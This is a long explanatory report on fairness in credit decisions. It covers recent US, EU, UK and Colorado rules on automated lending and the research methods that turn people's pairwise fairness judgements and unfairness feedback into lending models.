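The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed the test in a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau argues that ECOA's text does not mention disparate-impact claims and lacks the "effects-based" wording that courts have found in other statutes. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, including a Senate report saying courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

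Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, another federal consumer-protection agency, has also ended disparate-impact enforcement.

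The law is not settled. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to stop the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents these plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, says another suit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule.

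The change is also limited in scope. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. States have their own laws, and California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen enforcement against lending discrimination, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026).

The CFPB's other amendments restrict what a lender can do about a gap. A special purpose credit programme offers loans to people who would otherwise probably be rejected or get worse terms. For-profit lenders could previously limit such a programme to members of a disadvantaged group. They may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's online edition of the regulation.

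Measuring a gap can be difficult too. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex. A car lender that wants to compare approval rates between groups usually has to estimate applicants' race or sex from other information, such as names and addresses.

### US bank supervision in November 2026

Federal regulators have recently paid more attention to AI in lending without imposing many new duties. On November 4, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Following a presidential order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" as a synonym for artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers systems that do not outperform people.

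Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that covers credit decisions and is mostly about the rule and its management. A bank may document what a system is for, which data it can use and when a person must review its output. To judge how risky a use is, the bank may consider whether decisions can be reversed, how they affect customers and whether anyone can explain them. The OCC distinguishes between a person who approves an output before the bank acts on it and one who monitors the system and can intervene in practice.

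The OCC also mentions monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, which average performance can hide. Suppose a software fault causes one applicant in 2,000 to be wrongly rejected. A panel that reviews 500 randomly chosen decisions has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one of those errors (1 − (1,999/2,000)^500). Automated checks on every application would be far more likely to find the fault.

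The OCC says that its framework does not set enforceable standards or expectations, and that banks need not use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). The framework may still influence banks, because they typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026).

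Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework does too little for applicants because the OCC does not address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC’s AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already guarantees much of that explanation, since its duty to give reasons has no exception for complicated models. Independent audits would add more, such as checks for approval gaps.

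Better Markets also says the framework neglects the responsibility of boards and senior managers. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, they "may" identify accountable executives and assign responsibilities, so a bank that did neither would not breach the framework.

The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies in underwriting, according to PYMNTS. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a prohibited one. For example, a rule that requires three years of unbroken employment might reject more women than men because more women have taken time off to raise children. The lender's stated reason for rejecting each woman, "time in job", would still be accurate.

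PYMNTS links the warning to Barr, who is now a governor of the Federal Reserve. He described his November 16 speech, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026), as his fourth exclusively about AI in a year. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top regulator, has put more emphasis on banks' freedom to choose, saying in July that they should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

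### European Union

EU law gives applicants stronger rights to challenge a decision than US law does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. This right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

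On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended this protection to credit scores in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bureau would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

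It can be hard to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. A bank that rejects everyone below 60 points clearly does. The case is less clear if an employee reads the whole application but approves only one in fifty applicants below 60. A single file doesn't show that rate, so even whether an applicant has this right may depend on how the lender treats other people.

In a second SCHUFA ruling on the same day, the court held that a private bureau may not keep information about a person's release from remaining debts longer than the public insolvency register does. Germany's register showed this information for six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years. This is a requirement for the rule because it removes an input for every applicant, and no one had to show that the information had changed a particular decision.

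On February 27, 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to say to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. The court did not test whether such explanations help people, which a later section discusses.

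The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from November 20, 2026, sets more specific duties for most consumer loans of up to €100,000, excluding mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can get a clear explanation of the assessment, respond to it and ask for a human review. The lender must tell rejected applicants about these rights. The directive thus makes appeal a legal right, and Yurrita and colleagues found that people thought the process fairer when an applicant could appeal.

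The directive also restricts the rule's inputs. Lenders must assess an applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use sensitive data such as health records or information from social networks. A lender cannot justify using such data by showing that it improves predictions, although this argument made participants in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment more tolerant.

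Other EU laws prohibit indirect discrimination in services on grounds of sex or ethnic origin. Under these laws, a lender must justify a neutral practice that puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. This requirement resembles the effects test that the CFPB removed.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for those who develop and use AI systems. It classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, where other EU law does not already provide one.

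The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The duties may also not cover some ordinary scoring models, since Singh and colleagues report uncertainty about whether logistic regression counts as AI. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive avoid this problem because they apply to automated processing of personal data, whatever the method.

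### United Kingdom and Colorado

Rejected applicants are entitled to less information in the UK than in the US. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that rejects someone because of information from a credit bureau must say so and identify the bureau, but it need not list its principal reasons. If the decision was solely automated, data protection law requires the lender to let the applicant make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

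UK law is stricter about group effects than the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender must justify a practice that puts people with a protected characteristic, such as women, at a particular disadvantage. The minimum income for an overdraft could therefore be unlawful in the UK even if the lender never intended to exclude women. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others.

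The FCA supplements these duties with examples of good practice and areas for improvement in *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on December 1. The examples come from its supervision, its contact with industry and programmes in which firms test AI systems. They can show a lender how the FCA views particular conduct, but they give a rejected applicant no new rights.

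Colorado has gone further than US federal law on human review of automated decisions. The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also cover automated decisions about existing accounts. A borrower may care as much about how the lender responds to a late payment as about the original approval.

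The table sorts the main duties in the three larger jurisdictions by whether they concern a single decision or the whole rule.

| | Single decision | Rule and its use |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | principal reasons for a rejection; name of the company that supplied a consumer report | banned inputs, including race and sex; no penalty for being 62 or over; effects test for home loans |
| EU law | explanation, chance to respond and human review | no social network or sensitive data for consumer loans; justification of group disadvantages; AI Act duties on data, risk and human oversight |
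| UK law | name of the credit bureau; chance to contest a solely automated decision | justification of group disadvantages; monitoring of outcomes across groups |

A lender could meet every duty in the first column, sending each rejected applicant an accurate notice, and still operate an unlawful rule.

### Lenders' objections: trade secrets, gaming and cost

Credit bureaus have resisted giving detailed explanations because, they say, their methods are trade secrets. SCHUFA gave the woman in its case her score and a general account of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. The objection has some merit for simple rules. Telling Ben that he would have got the loan with debt payments at 40% of his income discloses all of Rule A. One explanation reveals much less about a rule that combines dozens of inputs, although a competitor could learn more by collecting many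 explanations.

The Court of Justice answered this objection in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. This procedure protects the company from publishing its model, but an applicant may have to bring a case to find out why she was rejected. Outside auditors could similarly check rule-level requirements under a duty of confidentiality.

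Another objection is that applicants who know the rule will game it. Under Rule A, Ben could pay off enough debt to qualify, which would probably make him a safer borrower. He could instead replace a reported debt with a private loan that does not appear in his credit file, which would lower his recorded payments by the same amount without lowering his risk.

Hidden debts can turn an expected profit into a loss. Suppose a lender approves 100 people whose records suggest a 10% risk of default. As before, it earns $8 on every $100 repaid and loses $60 on every $100 in default, so it expects to make $1.20 on each $100 it lends. If 20 of the 100 have hidden debts and a true risk of 25%, the average risk is 13% and the lender would lose an average of 84 cents on each $100.

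The risk that applicants will game a credit rule is a stronger argument for choosing inputs carefully than for keeping all reasons secret. A lender can verify debts from bank statements, or give more weight to facts that are hard to fake. Secrecy also harms applicants who would have made real improvements. If Ben doesn't know that his debts were the problem, he may spend a year building a longer credit history and be refused again. For decades, US lenders have had to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit, and they still use credit scores.

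The most practical objection to human review is its cost, which depends on whether lenders must review every rejection or only those where the applicant asks. Suppose a lender rejects 100,000 applications a year and each review takes half an hour. Reviewing all of them would take 50,000 hours. If only 2% of rejected applicants asked for a review, as the Consumer Credit Directive allows, it would take 1,000 hours. But a low request rate may mean that people do not know their rights, so reviewing only on request could miss many errors.

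Some rule-level checks take more work than others. Testing a points table for an age penalty takes little time, however many applicants there are. Validating a complex model and searching for alternatives with smaller group gaps requires specialist staff, which a small bank may not have. Under the OCC's approach, the level of scrutiny depends on a bank's size and the consequences of each use. Lighter scrutiny makes sense for an internal writing tool, but a rejection by a small bank can matter as much to an applicant as a rejection by a large one.

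Opponents of the CFPB's changes reply that discrimination also costs lenders money. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would earn an extra $2 billion a year if Black customers had the same access to financial products as white customers. The figure covers more than loans and does not show that any particular lender would profit from changing its rule. Still, a lender that rejects people who would have repaid loses their business, and it cannot detect the mistake from its own repayment records.

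## How can comparisons between applicants be turned into a lending rule?

A rater who thinks Ana deserves at least as good a decision as Ben has compared only two people, but the lender needs a rule for all applicants. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that treats each judgement as a constraint and searches for the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraints. In lending, the most accurate rule is the one that best predicts who will repay, so the lender uses repayment records to measure accuracy and raters' judgements to limit which rules it may choose.

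### Four answers about a pair

A rater sees the data of two applicants, here called Alice and Bob, and chooses one of four answers:

- The lender must treat Alice and Bob the same.
- The lender must treat Alice at least as well as Bob.
- The lender must treat Bob at least as well as Alice.
- The lender may treat them differently, with no constraint.

The method turns these answers into ordered pairs, in which the second person's chance of approval must be no lower than the first person's. "Alice at least as well as Bob" becomes (Bob, Alice), and the reverse answer becomes (Alice, Bob). A rater who wants the same treatment for both creates both pairs, because two chances are equal if neither is lower than the other. The last answer creates no pairs.

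Raters do not say whether Alice should get the loan. Jung and colleagues left that out on purpose, because they see fairness as equality between people and leave the correctness of decisions to the learning algorithm. They cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, since they were hitting everyone else too. Similarly, a lender that rejected everyone would be consistent with every answer a rater could give.

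Raters do not have to agree with one another. But if one rater wants Alice to do at least as well as Bob and another wants the reverse, a lender that strictly enforces both constraints has to give Alice and Bob equal chances, which neither rater asked for.

### The optimisation problem and its two tolerances

Satisfying every constraint exactly is usually impractical, so the method has two tolerances, gamma (γ) and eta (η). Gamma is the largest gap in approval chances between two paired applicants that doesn't count as a violation. Eta limits the average amount by which gaps exceed gamma.

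Let p_i be the probability that the rule approves applicant i. A rule can involve chance because the method may combine several simple rules and pick one at random for each decision. If eight out of ten such rules approve Bob and five approve Alice, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. Let w_ij be the share of raters who want applicant j to do at least as well as applicant i, let e_ij (zero or more) be the excess violation for that ordered pair, and let m be the number of ordered pairs that the panel judged. The lender looks for the rule with the lowest error rate on past loans, subject to

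p_i − p_j ≤ γ + e_ij, for every ordered pair (i, j)

(1/m) × Σ w_ij e_ij ≤ η

Suppose raters say the lender should treat Alice at least as well as Bob, and the allowed gap in approval probability, γ, is 0.1. If the rule approves Bob with probability 0.8 and Alice with probability 0.5, the gap is 0.3, and the excess violation is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

Whether the rule is still acceptable depends on η. Suppose 60% of raters wanted this constraint, the panel judged ten ordered pairs, and the rule violates no other constraint. The weighted average is then 0.6 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.012, so the rule fails if η is 0.01. Raising Alice's chance to 0.54 would reduce the average to 0.0096, and the rule would pass, although her chance would still be much lower than Bob's.

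A single violation changes the average less when the panel is larger. With 1,000 ordered pairs, the original violation adds only 0.00012. Even with γ at zero and unanimous raters, an η of 0.01 would let the lender completely reverse ten of those pairs, approving the person who should have done no better and rejecting the other. A lender that wants every pair to stay within γ has to set η to zero.

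The constraints also apply to chances of approval rather than to decisions, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this is a looser requirement. If Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance and the lender makes a separate random draw for each, they will get different decisions half the time. An applicant rejected this way might not agree that the lender had treated them equally.

### Searching for the rule

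Jung and colleagues set up the search as a game between two parts of a program, a learner that proposes a rule and an auditor that penalises violated constraints. In each round, the auditor shifts its penalties towards the constraints the learner has been violating, and the learner finds the rule with the lowest total of errors and penalties. If the rule favours Bob over Alice by too much, the auditor adds to the total for approving Bob and subtracts the same amount for approving Alice. The final rule is an equal mixture of the proposals from all the rounds, which is why it can involve chance.

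In each round, the learner sorts people into two classes when some mistakes are penalized more than others, which is a standard machine-learning problem. The researchers prove that if the learner solves this problem exactly, the final mixture comes close to the most accurate permissible rule. In practice, software solves it only approximately, so the proof does not fully cover real use. On real data, the method settled on a solution within about 1,000 rounds.

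### From judged pairs to new applicants

A lender will mostly apply its rule to people the panel never saw. Jung and colleagues therefore prove a generalisation theorem, which is a guarantee that results on a sample carry over to the population it came from. With enough applicants and enough judged pairs, the average excess violation on the judged pairs will very probably be close to the average on new pairs. This holds for all the available rules at once, so it covers whichever rule the search chooses to fit the judged pairs. More flexible types of rule require more data.

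The theorem assumes that the applicants in the sample are drawn independently and at random from the population the rule will serve. This is hard to achieve in lending, because a lender has repayment records only for people it approved. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are drawn at random from all pairs of those applicants. A lender that asked raters only about close cases, or only about pairs that had led to complaints, would violate this assumption.

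The guarantee has two other limits. It covers only an average, so the rule may still treat a particular new pair very differently from how the panel would want it treated. It also covers only this panel's views, and other raters might judge the new pairs differently.

Later work drops the single fixed sample. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), applicants arrive in rounds, and an auditor looks at each round's decisions and reports one unfair pair or none. The auditor never has to state a general standard, and the standard can change between rounds. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extends this approach to any number of auditors and to settings like lending, where the system learns outcomes only for people it approves. In those settings, the upper limit on total violations grows as T^(5/6), where T is the number of rounds. The limit on the average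 per round therefore falls towards zero, but halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

### The behavioural study

Jung and colleagues tested their method with 43 undergraduates, using criminal-justice records rather than credit data. The students were not affected by the decisions. The researchers say the results should not guide policy, and they offer the study as a template for work with affected people.

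The records described 5,829 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants. The students were shown each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether the defendant had been arrested again within two years. They said only whether a rule should treat the two people equally, so the study did not test answers that one person should be treated at least as well as another, such as the one about Alice and Bob. Together, the students produced 1,432 constraints, an average of 33 each.

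The researchers first found a separate rule for each student, with η set to zero and γ at various levels. Without any constraints, the most accurate rule made errors in 32% of cases. Some students' constraints reduced accuracy as much as mixing the best rule with random guesses would have. Other students' constraints allowed a large reduction in unequal treatment with only slightly more errors.

Students who set more constraints generally had less accurate rules (the correlation was 0.69 when γ was 0.3), but the choice of pairs also mattered. Among students who set about 16 constraints, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points. A lender that relied on a few raters could therefore get a very different rule depending on whom it recruited.

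The researchers pooled all 1,432 constraints, set γ to zero and varied η. They could match the accuracy of the unconstrained rule while violating the average constraint by about 25%. They take this to mean that about a quarter of the constraints accounted for all the loss of accuracy. That would be right if the rule broke a quarter of the constraints completely and satisfied the rest, but breaking every constraint by a quarter would give the same average.

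The result is also less striking when compared with chance, because a rule that predicts reoffending for half of all defendants will treat about half of all random pairs the same, whatever the raters want. The researchers measured these results on the same pairs they had used to find the rules, so the study did not test the generalisation theorem.

### Are cases easier to judge than principles?

The main argument for this method is that people can often recognise unfair treatment that they cannot define. Jung and colleagues give an example from tennis. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams for what she said to him in the 2018 US Open final, another player, James Blake, tweeted that he had said worse without being penalised. Blake could compare the two cases without a theory of how umpires should punish players. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) likewise describes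 fairness as something "one can identify but not necessarily describe".

If this is right, asking about pairs lets applicants influence a rule without understanding how it works or choosing from researchers' list of definitions. Jung and colleagues compare their method to machine learning in general, which succeeds by learning from examples when nobody can write down an adequate rule. The comparison is imperfect because a lender can check a predicted repayment against what the borrower later does, but no later event will show whether Alice deserved the same treatment as Bob.

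People's judgements of cases can also be unstable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, six of which appeared in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

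Lenders would face the same difficulty with applicants. Ana has lower debts than Ben and a longer credit history, so few people would need a panel to compare them. A panel would be more useful for comparing someone who has low debts and a two-year history with someone who has higher debts and a ten-year history, but raters' answers may be less stable for such a pair. Raters may also change their minds because experience has improved their judgment. Neither Jung's constraints nor a score fitted to the answers can distinguish a considered change from a lapse of attention.

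The evidence supports using comparisons where people have no principle to offer, but it is too thin to show that cases are easier to judge in general. People do not always struggle to state a principle, since some loan officers in Nakao's study asked for an affordability condition. Keswani's study did not test whether people would state the same principles each time, so its results do not show that principles are more reliable.

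### Learning a similarity measure

Jung's constraints build on an older idea, that a rule should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this precise using a similarity measure, which gives every pair of people a distance d between 0 (the same for the purpose at hand) and 1 (very different). For a decision to approve or reject, their condition is

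|p_i − p_j| ≤ d(i, j)

If the distance between Alice and Bob is 0.05 and the rule approves Bob with probability 0.8, it must approve Alice with a probability between 0.75 and 0.85. Unlike Jung's constraints, this condition is symmetrical, so it cannot require the rule to treat Alice at least as well as Bob without also limiting how much better it treats her. But a similarity measure covers every pair of applicants, including those no rater has seen.

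The difficulty is choosing the measure. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they wanted it to be public. They mention credit scores as a measure lenders already use. But if Ben thinks his credit score unfairly penalises a short history, a promise to treat people with similar scores alike will not satisfy him. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) argues more generally that agreeing on a measure would itself require solving a difficult fairness problem. Experts also find it hard to express their sense of similarity as a number, according to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019).

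Ilvento's solution is to learn the measure mostly from easier questions, such as "Is Ana more like Chloe or Ben?" The method starts with one reference person, say Ana, and uses a human judge's answers to rank all the other applicants by their distance from her. This takes roughly 10,000 questions for 1,000 applicants. The judge then gives numerical distances for a few people on the list, and the program fills in the rest.

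Suppose Ben is 0.6 from Ana and Dev is 0.7. The method estimates the distance between Ben and Dev as the difference, 0.1. The true distance cannot be smaller than this, so a rule that keeps Ben's and Dev's chances within 0.1 of each other also keeps them within the limit set by the true distance. But the true distance could be much larger if Ben and Dev differ from Ana in different ways, and the lender would then have to treat them more alike than necessary. Using several reference people and taking the largest estimate reduces this problem.

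The basic method assumes a judge who has no explicit biases, is perfectly consistent, and never changes their mind. Keswani's participants would not meet that standard. Ilvento also gives a version that allows limited errors in the numerical answers and lets the judge say a comparison is too close to call.

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to learn similarity measures from human judgements. They asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to rate how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend, then fitted the measures to the ratings for 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned measures were only slightly better than standard distance formulas at predicting ratings, but clearly better at predicting which of two defendants a third more closely resembled. However, the participants were rating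 risk, and two people may be equally risky without deserving equal treatment in every respect.

The same study shows how much raters' leniency can affect their judgements of single decisions. Participants also said whether they would grant each defendant bail. One granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while others granted it to none.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, removed the need for numerical answers and allowed for random errors by judges. Their tests included data on credit card default, but they simulated the judgments about cardholders from a similarity measure they invented. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover a similarity measure if one exists, but not whether people have one. The algorithm also had plenty of data, with more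 than 800,000 simulated answers about 120 people in the tests on artificial data.

A similarity measure doesn't determine how much difference in treatment is acceptable. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) treats this as a separate question. Ten annotators first judged which COMPAS defendants were similar, and a measure was fitted to their judgements. Then 30 Black and 30 white respondents each looked at 200 pairs that the measure had classed as similar, and said whether a gap between the two risk scores was acceptable. This is a way of asking people to set γ. The median tolerance was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents, but the evidence was too weak to establish a difference between the groups.

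Shah then trained models with these tolerances instead of a looser limit of 0.10. The share of tested pairs that exceeded the tolerances fell from 22% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. But Shah shows that a lender could meet such limits without changing any decision, by moving every score closer to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and Alice scores 0.4 and Bob 0.7. Dividing each score's distance from the cut-off by ten gives 0.49 and 0.52. The gap falls from 0.3 to 0.03, but the lender still approves Bob and rejects Alice. To protect applicants, raters' tolerances have to apply to decisions or chances of approval, not just to scores.

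Meeting a new panel's standard can also become harder if the lender must still meet an old panel's. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the existing standard allows neighbours to differ by at most 1/3. A new standard limits the gap to 1/6 for the two lowest scores and for the two highest. The lender could meet the new standard by moving each score by 1/12, but this would widen the gap between the middle two to 1/2. To meet both standards, it has to move some scores by 1/6, twice as far.

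Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, argue that limiting the difference in predictions between every two similar people can be too strict, and may not show which person's treatment is unusual. They instead compare each person's prediction with a weighted average for similar people. If Ben has a 30% chance of approval and people like him average 60%, the lender can investigate the 30-percentage-point gap. This makes problems easier to locate, but it would miss a rule that treats Ben and everyone like him equally badly.

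### Learning a score from preferences

Another way to use comparisons is to ask people which of two applicants should get the loan, then fit a score to their answers. Keswani and colleagues took this approach with kidney patients, using the Bradley-Terry model and scoring each patient by a weighted sum of their characteristics.

Suppose that, for a particular rater, each extra percentage point of income spent on debts lowers an applicant's score by 0.05, and each extra year of credit history raises it by 0.1. Ana spends 20 percentage points less of her income on debts than Ben does, and her credit history is six years longer, so her score is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 higher. Under the model, the probability that the rater would choose Ana is 83%.

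This calculation doesn't use repayment records. If raters care too much about long credit histories, a lender that follows their score will turn away people who would have repaid and lend to others who default. Under Jung's method, the lender fits a rule to repayment, and the same raters could only restrict that rule.

| | Constraints on pairs | Similarity measure | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
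| Typical question | Should the lender treat Alice at least as well as Bob? | Is Ana more like Chloe or Ben? | Should Ana or Ben get the loan? |
| What the method learns | a rule that respects the answers | a distance between any two applicants | a ranking of applicants |
| Role of repayment records | set the goal | set the goal when the lender fits its rule | none |
| What the lender must still choose | γ and η | how much treatment may differ at each distance | the cut-off for approval |

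Feedback on single decisions can help with the cut-off. Telukunta and Nadendla (2022), in *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback*, assume that a person who calls a decision unfair is comparing it with a hidden rule of their own. If a lender's decisions stay close to that rule, they will be nearly as consistent as the rule, but they will also share any faults it has, such as prejudice against young borrowers.

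Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analyse how to infer a person's priorities from their decisions in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. If a loan officer approves applicants with a default risk of up to 12% and rejects the rest, the cut-off shows how the officer weighs a default against a lost customer. An observer can find this cut-off only if some applicants have risks near 12%. If every applicant were certain either to repay or to default, officers with very different priorities would make identical decisions.

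Preference scores also rest on assumptions about how people think. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, note that a person may care about properties of the rule as a whole, such as whether one group bears a disproportionate burden. They prove that some of these priorities cannot be detected from the person's answers. Jung's questions are less affected by this problem because they link the decisions for two people, so a rater can ask for equal treatment within a pair. But a rater still cannot use them to set a limit on the approval gap between two groups.

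Raters may also be torn between priorities, such as rewarding Alice's careful borrowing and helping Bob recover from an illness. Forcing them to choose can produce arbitrary answers. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Jung's fourth answer lets raters avoid choosing, but it does not distinguish someone who is torn from someone who sees no need for a constraint. In both cases, the lender could treat Alice and Bob in whatever way best predicted repayment.

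## What happened when lay people gave feedback on loan decisions?

Researchers have asked members of the public to mark individual loan decisions as fair or unfair, changed a credit model in response, and measured the effect on accuracy and on gaps between groups. This feedback is simpler than the kind used in Jung's and Olson's studies, but those studies don't show what happens when people give feedback on loans. Jung's students compared criminal defendants, and Olson's team simulated its judgements about cardholders.

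### Retraining a model on "unfair" labels

Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, trained a boosted-tree model on 70,000 loans from a public dataset, using 49 inputs to predict which borrowers would have difficulty paying. They used Prolific to recruit 58 people without a background in AI and showed them the model's decisions on 1,000 other applications. For 20 minutes, participants could open any application, mark the decision as fair or unfair, and move sliders to change how much each input should count. They could not see how their feedback affected the model.

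The researchers used the labels to change the training data. When a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers added that application to the data with the decision reversed. They tried this with all the labels, with only the "unfair" labels, and with all the labels plus the slider settings. They then tested each new model on 30,000 loans they had set aside.

| | Original model | All labels | "Unfair" labels only | Labels and weights |
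|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.59% | 66.11% | 64.95% | 65.53% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The approval ratio, which is the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's, rose slightly in every case. If the model approved 60 of every 100 applicants from the favoured gender, a rise from 0.76 to 0.77 would mean one extra approval for about every 170 applicants of the other gender. The ratio for age stayed far below 0.8, a common warning level.

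Results on other group measures were mixed. Among applicants who would repay, the gap in approval rates between groups shrank by an average of 7%. But the gap between men and women in how reliably an approval predicted repayment, which started at only 0.02, grew in all three versions.

The measures of individual treatment mostly got worse. Consistency, which here means how often the model gives an applicant the same decision as the five most similar applicants, rose by at most about 1% in two versions and fell by about 1% in the other. The Theil index, which measures how unevenly the benefits of the decisions are distributed among individuals, worsened in all three, by up to 7%.

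Changes this small would be easier to interpret if they were compared with those in a model retrained on the same number of randomly flipped labels. Everyone also saw the applications in the same order, so many people labelled the same ones. This made the feedback less varied than might be expected from that number of participants, and the pooled data could contain opposite labels for the same applicant.

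Taka and colleagues also built a separate model from each person's feedback. About a quarter of the participants widened the gender gap in approval rates, and most of these also widened the gaps for marital status and age. The participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not explain who did so. The fairness results also depended on the metric. The average odds difference combines the approval gap among people who would repay with the gap among people who would not. By that measure, almost every participant made the model fairer between men and women, but most made it less fair by age and marital status.

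The researchers consider ignoring people who consistently give bad feedback, but recognise that what counts as bad depends on the metric. To filter out bad feedback, a lender would first have to decide which gaps matter and how to measure them, and it would then have less need of the feedback.

### Showing people the effects of their feedback

The researchers described participants in that study as "flying blind", so they ran another in which 66 people could watch the model change. After each piece of feedback, the software retrained the participant's model and updated its accuracy, approval ratios and average odds differences. Charts for gender, age and marital status appeared by default. Participants could mark decisions only as unfair, and could undo their latest change if they disliked its effect.

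The feedback had visible effects but did not reliably narrow the gaps in approval rates between groups. When the researchers pooled everyone's "unfair" labels, the approval ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.75 for marital status but fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for gender and from 0.68 to 0.63 for age. Adding the participants' weights made all three ratios worse than in the original model, with the ratio for age dropping to 0.53. If the model approved 60 of every 100 applicants in the favoured age group, it would approve about 32 of every 100 in the least favoured group, down from about 41. Taka and colleagues write that the gender ratio stayed above 0.8, but in their results it was 0.78 with the weights included. Accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.2% with labels alone and to 68.0% with weights.

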